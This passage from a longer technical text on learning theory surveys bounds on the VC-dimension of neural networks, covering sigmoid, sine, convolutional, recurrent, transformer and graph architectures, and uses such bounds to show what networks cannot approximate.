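| ReLU and other piecewise linear functions | $WL\log(W/L)$ | $WL\log W$ |
| Piecewise polynomial functions | $WL\log(W/L)$ | $WL^2 + WL\log W$ |
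| Sigmoid | $WL\log(W/L)$ | $(WU)^2$ |
| Sine, with unlimited inputs | infinite | infinite |

The lower bound for sigmoids follows from a remark by Bartlett and colleagues that their construction also works with a mixture of threshold units and linear units, which output their weighted sum. A sigmoid unit can approximate a threshold unit if its weights are very large. It can approximate a linear unit if they are very small, because its input then stays on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

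An architecture with a higher VC-dimension can produce every labelling of some larger set of inputs, and it needs more training examples in the worst case. A designer cannot tell from VC-dimension alone which network will predict better on a given task, because that also depends on whether the architecture can represent a good rule for the task and whether training finds it.

With threshold units, adding layers without adding weights raises the VC-dimension by at most a constant factor. With ReLUs, doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the largest VC-dimension possible with the same number of weights, and the amount of data needed in the worst case grows with it.

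Nobody has shown whether depth increases VC-dimension more for networks whose activation functions have curved polynomial pieces than for ReLU networks. The upper bound for the curved functions has an extra term, $WL^2$, which exceeds $WL\log_2 W$ only when the depth $L$ is greater than $\log_2 W$, or about 20 for a million weights. For shallower networks, the upper bounds for the two kinds have the same order, so they give no reason to treat them differently.

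The range for sigmoids is too wide to guide a choice. Researchers still rely on Karpinski and Macintyre's method for the upper bound. *$H^2(\Omega)$ A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems* (2026) uses it for networks with tanh units, whose activation function is a rescaled sigmoid. Better bounds exist when the inputs are discrete. Huang and Li show that if the inputs are whole numbers of limited size, the VC-dimension of a two-layer sigmoid network is at most of order $W$, up to logarithmic factors. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) uses a bound for discrete inputs on two-layer networks in which only the biases are adjustable.

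In exact arithmetic, weights near the input of a ReLU network can add more to its VC-dimension than weights near the output. One bit-extraction network has a million weights, 3,422 units and 103 layers. It stores 100 digits in each of 989,118 weights, all of which belong to the first unit, and it shatters about 98.9 million inputs, so its VC-dimension is at least that large. If those 989,118 weights instead connected the inputs directly to the output unit, the VC-dimension would be below 56 million, wherever the other 10,882 weights were.

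### Sine units and modular addition

Sine units can learn some tasks from little data, even though they have the highest possible VC-dimension. Huang and Li study modular addition. Each input is a list of $m$ whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, and the correct answer $y$ is the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. The network receives only the number of times each value occurs in the list. It has one output for each of the $p$ possible answers and chooses the answer with the largest output.

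Two hidden sine units are enough to solve this task exactly:

1. Give each occurrence of the value $r$ the weight $2\pi r/p$. The weighted sum is then an angle, and adding $p$ to the sum of the list turns it by a full circle, which leaves its sine unchanged.
2. Let one unit compute the sine of this angle. Shift the other by a quarter turn, so that it computes the cosine.
3. Combine the two so that the output for answer $q$ is $\cos(2\pi(y-q)/p)$. This is largest when $q = y$.

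If a bias supplies the quarter turn, the same two units work for lists of every length.

A two-layer ReLU network without biases needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ hidden units for lists of length $m$. This lower bound is weak at moderate sizes, requiring only 8 units for $p = 97$ and $m = 811$. Huang and Li also prove that no such network, however wide, can be exact for two lengths that leave different remainders after division by $p$. Multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies every output by the same number, so the largest output stays the largest. With $p = 5$, the network must therefore give the same answer for a list of three 1s as for a list of four 1s, although the correct answers are 3 and 4.

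The infinite VC-dimension of sine units doesn't prevent learning here because the inputs are counts, which are whole numbers between 0 and $m$. For such inputs, the sine of a weighted sum is a polynomial of degree at most $m$ in the sines and cosines of the individual weights. We can then bound the number of labellings by counting the sign patterns of polynomials, as for ReLU networks, and the degree affects the bound only through its logarithm.

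For a two-layer network with $d$ hidden units, Huang and Li conclude that on the order of $dp$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for training and test error to be close. With two sine units, this is on the order of $p$ examples. Standard training methods such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam cannot do much better, because they treat the $p$ answers as arbitrary symbols, so the training data must include most of the answers before the network can predict them.

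The bound of order $dp$ is the same for ReLUs, so it gives sine units no advantage at equal width. In theory, sine units have the advantage that two of them can represent the rule, while the number of ReLUs has to grow with the length of the list. In Huang and Li's experiments, sine networks also predicted better than ReLU networks of the same width, which this bound does not explain.

The difference was largest on lists longer than any in training. Huang and Li trained networks with 1,024 hidden units and no biases on lists of 2 to 19 numbers. Given enough training examples, the sine networks remained almost perfect on lists of up to 811 numbers, while the ReLU networks did no better than guessing. A small transformer also needed fewer examples with sine units than with ReLUs. But periodic functions suit modular addition unusually well, so these results are no reason to expect the same advantage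 on images or text.

### Convolution with equal units or equal weights

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter or kernel, at every position of an image. Whether this sharing lowers or raises the VC-dimension depends on what we hold equal when comparing networks.

A ReLU network for 28 by 28 images might have two convolutional layers, each with 32 3-by-3 filters. The network adds up the second layer's outputs and compares the total with a cut-off. The two layers have 9,568 weights in total. Each layer has 25,088 units, one for each filter at each position.

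A fully connected network with the same units has about 649 million weights. It can copy the convolutional network by repeating the shared weights and setting the rest to zero, so its VC-dimension is at least as high. *On the VC dimension of deep group convolutional neural networks* (Sepliarskaia, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) proves an upper bound of about 793,000 on the convolutional network's VC-dimension. The construction with slices shows that the fully connected network can shatter about 13 million inputs. With equal units, weight sharing therefore lowers the VC-dimension at least sixteenfold.

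The convolutional network has the advantage when both networks have the same number of weights. With 9,568 weights, it has 50,176 units, while a fully connected two-layer network with 784 inputs can have only 12 hidden units.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues compare ReLU networks with and without weight sharing, given the same number of weights $W$ and layers $L$. Their theorems cover group convolution, which extends sharing from shifts to other transformations, such as rotations. Let $r$ be the number of transformed positions at which the network applies each filter, such as 784 for shifts of a 28 by 28 image, and let $V$ be the largest VC-dimension without sharing. The largest VC-dimension with group convolution is at least a constant times $\max(V, W\log r)$ and at most another constant times $V + LW\log r$.

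With $W$ and $L$ fixed, the VC-dimension thus grows without limit as the resolution $r$ increases, and eventually exceeds that of every fully connected network with the same $W$ and $L$. The theorem does not give the resolution at which this happens, because its constants are unknown. If we set them all to 1, $W\log r$ exceeds the fully connected upper bound $WL\log W$ only when $r$ is larger than $W^L$. For 10,000 weights and three layers, that is a trillion positions, so the theorem does not prove a strict ranking at any realistic resolution.

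### Two adjustable numbers and no limit on the VC-dimension

Sharing can separate the VC-dimension from the number of weights almost completely. Petersen and Sepliarskaia (2022), in *VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks*, study a network with a fixed kernel $K$ and only two adjustable numbers, $c_1$ and $c_2$. It gives an image $f$ the label 1 if

$$\sum_{g}\max\{0,\ (f * K)(g) + c_1\} + c_2 > 0,$$

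where $(f*K)(g)$ is the result of applying the kernel at the transformation $g$. The sum runs over the whole group of transformations, so the label does not change if we transform the image.

For each value of $c_1$, the sum gives every image a score, and $c_2$ sets the cut-off between the labels. To shatter $m$ images, the network must be able to bring any chosen subset to the top of the ranking by changing $c_1$. The number of rankings it can produce depends on the size $n$ of the group. As $c_1$ changes, each of the $mn$ ReLU terms switches on or off once, which divides the possible values of $c_1$ into at most $mn+1$ intervals. Within an interval, the scores of the $m$ images are straight lines, and each pair crosses at most once. Petersen and Sepliarskaia deduce that there are at most $m(m+1)/2$ labellings per interval, so shattering requires

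$$2^m \le \frac{m(m+1)}{2}\,(mn+1).$$

For the 784 shifts of a 28 by 28 image whose edges wrap around, this limits the VC-dimension to at most 22. The matching construction gives a kernel with a VC-dimension of at least 7. For large groups, the highest VC-dimension a kernel can achieve is close to $\log_2 n$.

If the group is infinite, as with rotations by any angle, there is no such limit. For every number $N$, some kernel gives the two-parameter network a VC-dimension of at least $N$. The kernel may depend on $N$, so the theorem doesn't provide a single kernel with which the network shatters arbitrarily large sets, although Petersen and Sepliarskaia describe the result as an infinite VC-dimension.

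With a suitable kernel, a larger group allows more labellings because it adds terms to the sum. This contradicts the common intuition that a larger group should lower the network's VC-dimension, since it makes the network invariant to more differences between images.

### A task that needs far less data with convolution

For a designer, the more pressing question is how much data each architecture needs on a particular task. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) answer it for an artificial task. Each input has $2d$ pixels, drawn independently from a normal distribution. The label is 1 if the sum of the squared pixels is larger in the first half than in the second. Fully connected networks trained by common methods need on the order of $d^2$ examples to reach a fixed accuracy, while a two-layer convolutional network needs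 a number that does not depend on $d$.

A convolutional network can need few training examples because its VC-dimension can be small. It can square every pixel with the same filter and add up the squares in each half of the image. Its output unit then only has to draw a line in the plane of the two sums, so its VC-dimension is at most 3, however many pixels there are. If the training error is zero, the sharper bound guarantees a test error of at most 10% with probability at least 95% from about 1,090 examples.

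The large number is harder to prove because a fully connected network with enough units can also represent the rule, and its high VC-dimension does not imply that training will fail to find it. Li and colleagues therefore use a property of the training method. If a fully connected network starts from normally distributed random weights and learns by SGD, rotating all training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged on average over the random start. So if the network can learn the original rule, it must also be able to learn every rotated version.

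The class of rotated rules has VC-dimension of order $d^2$. By the standard lower bound, every training method therefore has some input distribution on which it requires on the order of $d^2$ examples. But this distribution may depend on the method, so the argument does not give a single task that is hard for all of them.

Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of labels a learner needs when the inputs follow a normal distribution, which looks the same after any rotation. They show that the number of rotated rules that differ noticeably from one another grows exponentially with $d^2$. Each label provides at most one bit of information about which rule is correct, so the learner needs on the order of $d^2$ labels.

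In a related task, the network must predict a weighted sum of the squared pixels, with unknown weights. For 784 pixels, a fully connected network trained in this way needs at least 154,251 examples to reduce its average squared error to half the average squared output. A convolutional network needs at most 784 examples to learn the sum exactly.

The proof does not cover Adam, because Adam treats each weight separately and so depends on the choice of axes. But the predictions of a fully connected network trained with Adam stay the same on average if we shuffle the pixels of all images in the same way, so the network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. Li and colleagues use this in a second task, where the input is a row of $d$ pixels that wraps around and the network has to distinguish two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels with a black one between them.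 A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to reach an average test error of 25%. For a convolutional network, seven examples are enough to make no errors with probability at least 95%, whatever the length of the row.

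## Comparing recurrent networks, transformers and graph networks

A convolutional network reuses its weights across an image of fixed size. Recurrent networks, transformers and graph networks reuse theirs on inputs of any size, so the same weights can process a sentence or a whole book. Their VC-dimension can therefore depend on the size of the input even when the architecture stays the same. To measure it at a given size, we count the inputs in the largest set of that size of input that the network shatters. If this count grows without limit as the inputs get larger, the network has infinite VC-dimension on inputs of all sizes together, and no fixed number of examples is enough for every source.

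### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one entry at a time. Its units hold a list of numbers, the state $x(t)$, and at each step the network computes a new state from the old one and the next entry $u(t)$:

$$x(t+1) = \sigma(A\,x(t) + B\,u(t)).$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ contain the weights, and $\sigma$ applies the activation function to each unit. The label depends on a weighted sum of the final state. After $k$ steps, the network has done the same computation as a feedforward network with $k$ layers that all use the same weights.

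Koiran and Sontag, in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, bound the VC-dimension of recurrent networks with $w$ weights that read sequences of $k$ real numbers. The lower bounds hold for at least one network of the given size, and mostly when $k$ is large compared with $w$.

| Activation function | At least of order | At most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $w\log k$ | $w\log k$ |
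| Threshold | $w\log(k/w)$ | the smaller of $wk\log(wk)$ and $w^2 + w\log(wk)$ |
| Curved polynomial, such as $z^2$ | $wk$ | $wk$ |
| Piecewise polynomial, such as ReLU | $wk$ | $w^2k$ |
| Sigmoid | $wk$ | $w^4k^2$ |

Several of the upper bounds come from treating the network as a feedforward one with $k$ layers. A recurrent network of $n$ sigmoid units then becomes a feedforward network of $kn$ units, so Karpinski and Macintyre's bound of order $(WU)^2$ becomes $(wkn)^2$, which is at most of order $w^4k^2$. The lower bounds show that in most cases the VC-dimension does grow in proportion to the length, even though the layers all share the same $w$ weights.

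The lower bound of order $wk$ uses bit extraction, with time steps in place of layers. Each input is a sequence of zeros with a single nonzero entry. If that entry is $i$ and arrives at step $j$, the label is the $j$th binary digit of the $i$th stored number. At each step, the network reads the next digit of every stored number. When the nonzero entry arrives, the network copies the current digit of the selected number, and an output unit keeps that digit until the end of the sequence. A network with 1,402 weights can store 100 numbers. On sequences of length 1,002 it shatters 100,000 inputs, about 71 per weight, but each stored number must have 1,000 binary digits.

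Threshold units cannot hold such numbers. A network of $n$ threshold units has at most $2^n$ states, so its behaviour depends only on its starting state and a table giving the next state for each current state and sequence entry. Koiran and Sontag bound the VC-dimension by counting the possible tables. Their bound grows logarithmically with sequence length, and only because longer sequences can contain more distinct numbers. If all entries are 0 or 1, the VC-dimension is at most of order $wn + w\log w$, however long the sequences are.

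For ReLU units, counting regions in weight space layer by layer gives a better upper bound than the one in the table. This method still works when all layers share their weights, and the resulting bound is of order $wk\log(wk)$, close to the lower bound. For sigmoids, the gap between the lower bound of $wk$ and the upper bound of $w^4k^2$ remains wide. As of September 2026, Dooley and colleagues knew of no progress on narrowing it.

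### How attention works

A transformer processes all positions of a sequence in the same few layers. In language models, each position holds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position, and each layer updates these lists in two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between positions. The second applies a small feedforward network to each position separately.

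To compute attention, the layer multiplies each position's list by three sets of weights to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it computes scores by taking the inner product of that position's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier position. The position then receives an average of these positions' values, in which values with higher scores count for more. A layer can do this several times in parallel, with separate weights, and each copy is called a head.

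Softmax attention, the usual kind in language models, gives each position a weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 lead to weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Hard attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or averages over the positions that tie for it. Theorists often study hard attention because it avoids exponentials.

Attention by itself does not use word order, so transformers usually add a positional encoding, a list of numbers that depends only on a word's position.

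### Transformers with hard attention

Yang, Srebro and Li proved nearly matching bounds for hard attention in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (June 2026). A transformer with $L$ layers, $W$ weights and a context of $T$ tokens has a VC-dimension at most of order

$$LW\log(TW),$$

and some such transformers reach the order $LW\log(TW/L)$. Earlier work had shown only that the VC-dimension of a transformer of fixed size can grow like $\log T$, which left open whether the context adds to the effect of the weights or multiplies it. The new lower bound shows that it multiplies it.

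For a transformer with a billion weights, increasing the input from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens raises $TW$ from $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$, so the logarithm and the upper bound both rise by a quarter. The same increase multiplies the VC-dimension of a recurrent network by 1,000 if that VC-dimension is of order $wk$. The recurrent network goes through one more layer for each additional entry, while the transformer's depth stays the same.

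The proof of the upper bound extends the count of regions used for ReLU networks, within which everything the network computes is a polynomial in the weights. Hard attention adds another kind of switch, because a small change in the weights can change which position has the highest score. For a query $q$ and two positions with keys $k_1$ and $k_2$, the sign of

$$q \cdot (k_1 - k_2)$$

determines which of them ranks higher, and a value of zero means a tie. This expression is again a polynomial in the weights. Once all these signs are fixed, so is the set of top-scoring positions, and attention returns a plain average of their values. The lists therefore remain polynomials, and the proof can go on to the next ReLUs.

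With 1,000 tokens, one head makes about 167 million such comparisons per input, and the number grows like $T^3$. In Warren's lemma, the number of polynomials is part of a base raised to the power $W$, so taking the logarithm turns $T^3$ into $3W\log T$ for each layer. Summing over the $L$ layers gives the term $LW\log T$, up to a constant factor.

### Retrieving labels from the context

For the lower bound, Yang, Srebro and Li use the context as a table of all possible labellings. Suppose there are nine positions, where the last holds the query and the others, numbered 0 to 7, stand for the eight ways to label three inputs. In the first input, each of these eight positions holds the first binary digit of its number, counting from the right. In the second and third inputs, it holds the second and third digits.

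To give the three inputs the labels 1, 0 and 1, the transformer stores the address 5, since 5 has the digits 1, 0 and 1. Attention then has to find position 5. With a stored address $r$, the score of position $t$ is

$$2rt - t^2,$$

which is largest for the position closest to $r$. For $r = 5$, positions 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. Attention selects position 5 and reads the digit it shows, which is the correct label for each input. Changing the stored address changes the labelling, so the transformer shatters the three inputs.

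One lookup provides about $\log_2 T$ labels, or 9 for a context of 1,000 tokens and 19 for a million. The construction uses every layer by storing a list of $L$ addresses in a single weight, written one after another as digits in base $2T$. Each layer looks up the first address and removes it, which moves the next one to the front. With on the order of $W$ such weights, the transformer shatters on the order of $LW\log T$ inputs. The rest of the lower bound comes from the ReLU networks inside the transformer.

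The construction needs very precise weights. With 50 layers and a million tokens, each list of addresses takes about 1,050 bits, while language models usually store a weight in 16 bits or fewer.

The upper bound also depends on the kind of unit. Language models often use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums after applying an activation function to one of them. If that function is a ReLU, the same method gives a bound of order $WL^2$ instead of $WL$, ignoring logarithms.

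### Learning from worked reasoning steps

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. Yang, Srebro and Li also work out how many examples a transformer needs when it learns from solutions that include these steps. Each training example consists of a prompt of $T$ tokens and a solution of $T'$ tokens, the last of which is the answer. They assume that some transformer in the class produces all of these solutions exactly, and they test the trained transformer only on its answers.

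The obvious method is to choose a transformer that predicts every token of every solution correctly when given the correct tokens before it. This is called teacher forcing. To bring the test error below $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of examples at most of order

$$\frac{LW\log((T+T')W)}{\varepsilon},$$

up to a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and a term for the confidence level. No other way of using the solutions can do much better in the worst case, because every method needs on the order of $LW\log((T+T')W/L)/\varepsilon$ examples for some class of transformers and some source.

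The proof replaces shattering with two variants of it. The upper bound uses one fixed reference solution for each prompt. A class trace-shatters the prompts if, for every subset of them, some transformer in the class reproduces the reference solutions for exactly that subset. For the lower bound, a class answer-shatters the prompts if it can produce every combination of final answers without changing any earlier tokens.

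Longer solutions contain more tokens to learn from, but the lower bound shows that they do not always reduce the number of examples needed, because the steps can be uninformative. In the construction, the transformer writes out a table of all binary strings of a certain length, which is the same for every labelling. A stored address selects one row of the table, but it affects only the last token. The steps therefore reveal nothing about the address, and each solution reveals only its own answer.

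Real solutions usually reveal much more about how to solve other problems. The theorem also doesn't compare learning from solutions with learning from answers alone, because Yang, Srebro and Li leave open how many examples a learner needs if it sees only the answers. They ignore how hard it is to find a transformer that fits the data.

### Transformers with softmax attention

For softmax attention, the known bounds are much further apart. Dooley and colleagues fix the architecture and let only the input length $n$ grow. They prove that the VC-dimension is at most of order $n^4$ and construct transformers for which it is at least of order $n$.

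The exponential in softmax attention makes the proof harder. Every position always receives some share of the attention, and the shares change smoothly with the weights, so we can no longer divide weight space into regions where the output is a polynomial. Dooley and colleagues therefore use Karpinski and Macintyre's method, which counts the separate pieces of surfaces defined by exponentials.

ReLUs have a corner at zero, so the proof describes the network by a collection of smooth functions, one for each combination of active ReLUs. It also introduces new variables to eliminate the division in attention and the square roots in layer normalisation, which rescales each list of numbers. This leaves about one exponential for each pair of positions in each head and layer, or on the order of $n^2$ in total. By Khovanskii's theorem, the logarithm of the number of pieces grows like the square of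 the number of exponentials, which gives $n^4$.

The lower bound comes from functions that depend only on how many 1s a string of $n$ bits contains. This number ranges from 0 to $n$, so the class of all such functions shatters a set of $n+1$ strings, one for each count. Dooley and colleagues show that a single transformer can compute any of these functions if we choose its positional encoding to suit the function.

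The hard-attention bounds, by contrast, assume a positional encoding that training cannot change, so the two results do not prove that softmax attention has a higher VC-dimension than hard attention when both use the same fixed encoding. Much of the growth in the lower bound may come from the freedom to choose the encoding.

The $n^4$ bound is of little use as a guarantee on test error. Even if we set the unknown constant to 1, the bound is a trillion for 1,000 tokens, and the number of examples needed for a small error is even larger. But it applies to transformers close to the ones in use, with layer normalisation and no limit on the size of the weights or inputs.

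### Graph networks and colour refinement

A graph consists of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are edges. A graph network keeps a list of numbers for each node. Each layer updates a node's list by combining it with the sum of the neighbours' lists, using the same weights for every node. After the last layer, the network adds up the lists of all nodes and computes a label for the whole graph from the sum.

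Such a network can tell two graphs apart only if a procedure called colour refinement, or the 1-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, can. All nodes start with the same colour, unless they carry features such as the type of atom. In each round, two nodes of the same colour receive different colours if their neighbours' colours differ. After one round, the colour of a node without features records how many neighbours it has. The test tells two graphs apart if some colour occurs more often in one than in the other. It cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours.

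If the Weisfeiler-Leman test gives two nodes the same colour, a graph network computes the same numbers for both. The network therefore gives the same label to any two graphs the test cannot tell apart, so no shattered set can contain both. *WL meet VC* (Morris, Geerts and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for graphs with a limited number of nodes and yes/no features, the VC-dimension of graph networks with $L$ layers equals the number of graphs that $L$ rounds of the test can tell apart, provided the networks can be as wide as necessary.

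For instance, there are seven graphs with at most three nodes and no node features. One round of the test tells them all apart, so wide one-layer networks shatter all seven. The number of distinguishable graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of nodes. But shattering them requires wider and wider networks, so this growth doesn't show what happens when the number of weights is fixed.

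With a fixed number of weights, growth is far slower. Morris and colleagues consider graphs whose nodes have at most $u$ different colours. For ReLU networks with $P$ weights and $L$ layers, they prove an upper bound of order

$$LP\log(uP).$$

The number of nodes does not appear in the bound, because nodes of the same colour do the same computation and the proof can merge them. If every node has the same number of neighbours and no features, there is only one colour, even in a graph with a million nodes. The number of colours $u$ is at most the number of nodes, so the VC-dimension grows at most logarithmically with the number of nodes.

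### One weight and graphs of any size

The logarithm still grows without limit, so a small graph network has infinite VC-dimension when graph size is unbounded. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (Daniëls and Geerts, 2024) shows this with one layer, one number per node and one weight that changes between labellings. That weight is a whole number $\gamma$ whose binary digits are the labels. The network's activation function has a narrow peak, so the output is 1 if the graph contains a node with exactly $\gamma + 2$ neighbours and 0 otherwise.

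To shatter two graphs, we use the numbers 0 to 3. The first graph has a node for each number whose last binary digit is 1 (1 and 3), and the second has a node for each number whose second-to-last binary digit is 1 (2 and 3). The node for the number n has n + 2 neighbours, which have no other connections.

| Labels | $\gamma$ | Neighbours needed | First graph (nodes with 3 and 5) | Second graph (nodes with 4 and 5) |
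|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | no | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | yes | no |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 4 | no | yes |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 5 | yes | yes |

The same construction works for any number of graphs, but the graphs grow exponentially with that number. In a similar construction by Morris and colleagues, shattering 20 graphs requires each to have on the order of a million nodes. They also show that the VC-dimension of such networks depends on the number of bits in the weights, and see this as a further reason to store weights with low precision.

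For smooth activation functions, D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli (2024), in *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions*, prove an upper bound of order $p^4N^2$, where $p$ is the number of weights and $N$ the number of nodes. Pfaffian functions are solutions of certain polynomial differential equations, and include the sigmoid, tanh and arctangent. The bound has the same form as the one for sigmoid recurrent networks because the proof treats the graph network as a feedforward network that repeats its units at every node. Counting colours instead of nodes gives a bound of order $p^4C^2$, where $C$ is the largest number of colours in a graph. The paper gives no matching lower bound, so the VC-dimension may grow much more slowly.

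### Do distinguishable graphs predict test error?

Morris and colleagues tested their theory on collections of molecules and proteins. On a data set of enzymes, increasing the width from 4 to 1,024 numbers per node raised the training accuracy from 31% to 99.8% and the test accuracy from 25% to 54%. The generalisation gap grew from about 6 to about 45 percentage points, as the theory suggests. But the wide network still had more than twice the test accuracy of the narrow one, so it was the better choice despite its higher VC-dimension.

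They also varied the number of layers. On a data set of molecules that may cause mutations, the number of distinguishable graphs rose from 2,819 without message-passing layers to 4,317 with three, and the gap rose from 1.5 to 16.6 points. Both barely changed with more layers. On a larger data set, MCF-7, the number of distinguishable graphs more than doubled while the gap stayed close to zero. Training accuracy remained at about 92%, so the additional freedom did not make these networks fit the training data better.

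Later work replaces the count of all possible graphs with a count of those in the sample. Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on the training inputs. If the test sorts $m$ training graphs into $p$ groups that it cannot split further, the Rademacher complexity of a network with outputs between −1 and 1 is at most

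$$\sqrt{p/m}.$$

The bound is small if colour refinement sorts the training graphs into relatively few groups, each made up of graphs it cannot tell apart. With 4,000 graphs in 40 groups, the bound is 0.1. In practice, though, colour refinement tends to tell nearly all graphs apart. Morris and colleagues found that three rounds sorted the 4,110 molecules in the NCI1 data set into 4,039 groups. The bound for the whole data set is then 0.99, which gives no useful guarantee because the highest possible value is 1.

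Carrasco and colleagues extend their bound to networks that can tell more graphs apart than colour refinement can. These networks have at least as many groups, so the bound for them is at least as high. They conclude that networks generalise worse when they can distinguish more graphs, but a higher upper bound does not show that the test error is higher. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions under which such networks separate the two labels by a larger margin and predict better. In August 2026, *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* still listed a useful theory of test error for graph networks as an open problem, because the existing bounds are often vacuous and do not show which features of the graphs matter.

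### Growth with input size

The table compares the three families when the architecture stays the same and only the input grows. It leaves out all factors that depend on the number of weights or layers.

| Network | Input size | Grows at least like | Grows at most like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, threshold units, entries 0 or 1 | length $k$ | no growth | no growth |
| Recurrent, threshold units, real entries | length $k$ | $\log k$ | $\log k$ |
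| Recurrent, piecewise polynomial units | length $k$ | $k$ | $k$ |
| Recurrent, sigmoid units | length $k$ | $k$ | $k^2$ |
| Transformer, hard attention | tokens $T$ | $\log T$ | $\log T$ |
| Transformer, softmax attention | tokens $n$ | $n$, if the positional encoding can change | $n^4$ |
| Graph network, piecewise linear units | nodes $N$ | $\log N$ | $\log N$ |
| Graph network, sigmoid units | nodes $N$ | no lower bound from D'Inverno and colleagues | $N^2$ |

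For long inputs, hard-attention transformers need less data than recurrent networks, but this holds only for worst-case sources and networks with unlimited precision. The bounds also assume that training and test inputs come from the same source, so they do not cover a model that trains on short texts and then handles long ones.

### Differences from deployed models

Besides precision, deployed language models differ from the transformers in the hard-attention result in three ways. They normally use softmax attention, they include layer normalisation, and some learn their positional encoding. A learned encoding adds weights for every position, so $W$ itself grows with the context length. Many models instead rotate queries and keys by fixed angles that depend on position. The attention scores are then still polynomials in the weights, so the count of regions should also apply to these models.

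Assuming exact real arithmetic makes the largest difference to these bounds. A fixed architecture with $W$ weights of $b$ bits each has a VC-dimension of at most $bW$, even when inputs of all sizes are counted together. A transformer with a billion 16-bit weights thus has a VC-dimension of at most 16 billion, whether its context is 1,000 tokens or a million. For exact real arithmetic, the formula $LW\log_2(TW)$, without its constant, gives about 957 billion for the same number of weights with $L = 24$ layers and $T = 1{,}000$ tokens.

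Rounding could in principle let a real model compute functions that its idealised version cannot, although it cannot raise the VC-dimension above $bW$. Dooley and colleagues doubt that trained models use rounding in this way. Engineers routinely round language models' weights to fewer bits after training, and the models lose little accuracy.

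## Using VC-dimension to prove that a network cannot represent a function

An upper bound on VC-dimension also limits what a network can compute. The example ReLU network with 78,601 weights has a VC-dimension of at most about 1.68 million, so any two million images have some labelling that the network cannot produce, whatever its weights.

To show that a network cannot compute every function in a family, we look for a set of inputs that is larger than the network's VC-dimension and on which the family produces every labelling. If the network could compute every function in the family, it would shatter this set. No set larger than its VC-dimension can be shattered, so there is at least one function in the family that the network cannot compute. The argument also covers networks that only approximate the functions, as long as the approximation is good enough to recover the labels.

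### Bumps on a grid

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, finds how many weights a ReLU network needs to approximate a family of smooth functions. The family contains every function of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 whose values and partial derivatives up to order $n$ lie between −1 and 1. An architecture approximates the family with error $\varepsilon$ if, for each function in it, some setting of the weights keeps the network's output within $\varepsilon$ of the function's value at every input.

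Placing $N$ points along each axis makes a grid of $N^d$ points. At each grid point, we either add a smooth bump of height $h$ or leave the function at zero. The bumps are too narrow to overlap, so we can make these choices independently. Making a bump $N$ times narrower multiplies its $n$th derivatives by $N^n$, so the function stays in the family only if $h$ is at most a constant times $N^{-n}$.

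Now suppose an architecture approximates all these functions with error $\varepsilon = h/3$. Its output is at least $2h/3$ at a grid point with a bump and at most $h/3$ at one without. If we give the label 1 to outputs above $h/2$, the network produces every labelling of the grid. Its VC-dimension is therefore at least $N^d$, which is a constant times $\varepsilon^{-d/n}$. A ReLU network with $W$ weights has a VC-dimension at most of order $W^2$, so

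$$W \ge c\,\varepsilon^{-d/(2n)},$$

where $c$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

The bound is stronger for networks whose depth grows no faster than a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They need $\varepsilon^{-d/n}$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, and Yarotsky constructs networks that achieve this bound.

### How fast the requirement grows

Suppose the functions have slope at most 1 along each axis, so $n = 1$, and the allowed error is 0.02. With ten grid points along each axis, the bumps can be 0.045 high, which is high enough to distinguish them from zero. The network must then shatter $10^d$ points. If it stores each of its $W$ weights in 32 bits, its VC-dimension is at most $32W$, so it needs at least $10^d/32$ weights. The last column leaves out a constant factor.

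| Inputs $d$ | Points to shatter | Weights needed at 32 bits each | Weights needed at unlimited precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 million | 31,250 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 312.5 million | 100,000 |
| 20 | $10^{20}$ | $3 \times 10^{18}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 784 | $10^{784}$ | $3 \times 10^{782}$ | $10^{392}$ |

This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality, and smoothness reduces it. Making the error ten times smaller multiplies the number of grid points by $10^{d/n}$. For ten inputs, that is ten billion if $n = 1$ but only 100 if $n = 5$. Networks with far fewer weights than the number in the last row still classify 784-pixel images well, so classifying them does not require a network that can approximate the whole family.

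The same reasoning applies to transformers. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (He, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for functions of bounded slope, a transformer needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/4}$ layers, and that on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ layers are enough.

Yarotsky's proof depends on measuring the error at the worst input. If we average the error over all inputs, a network can be badly wrong at isolated grid points while barely increasing the average. *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) extends the lower bound to average error with a more elaborate argument.

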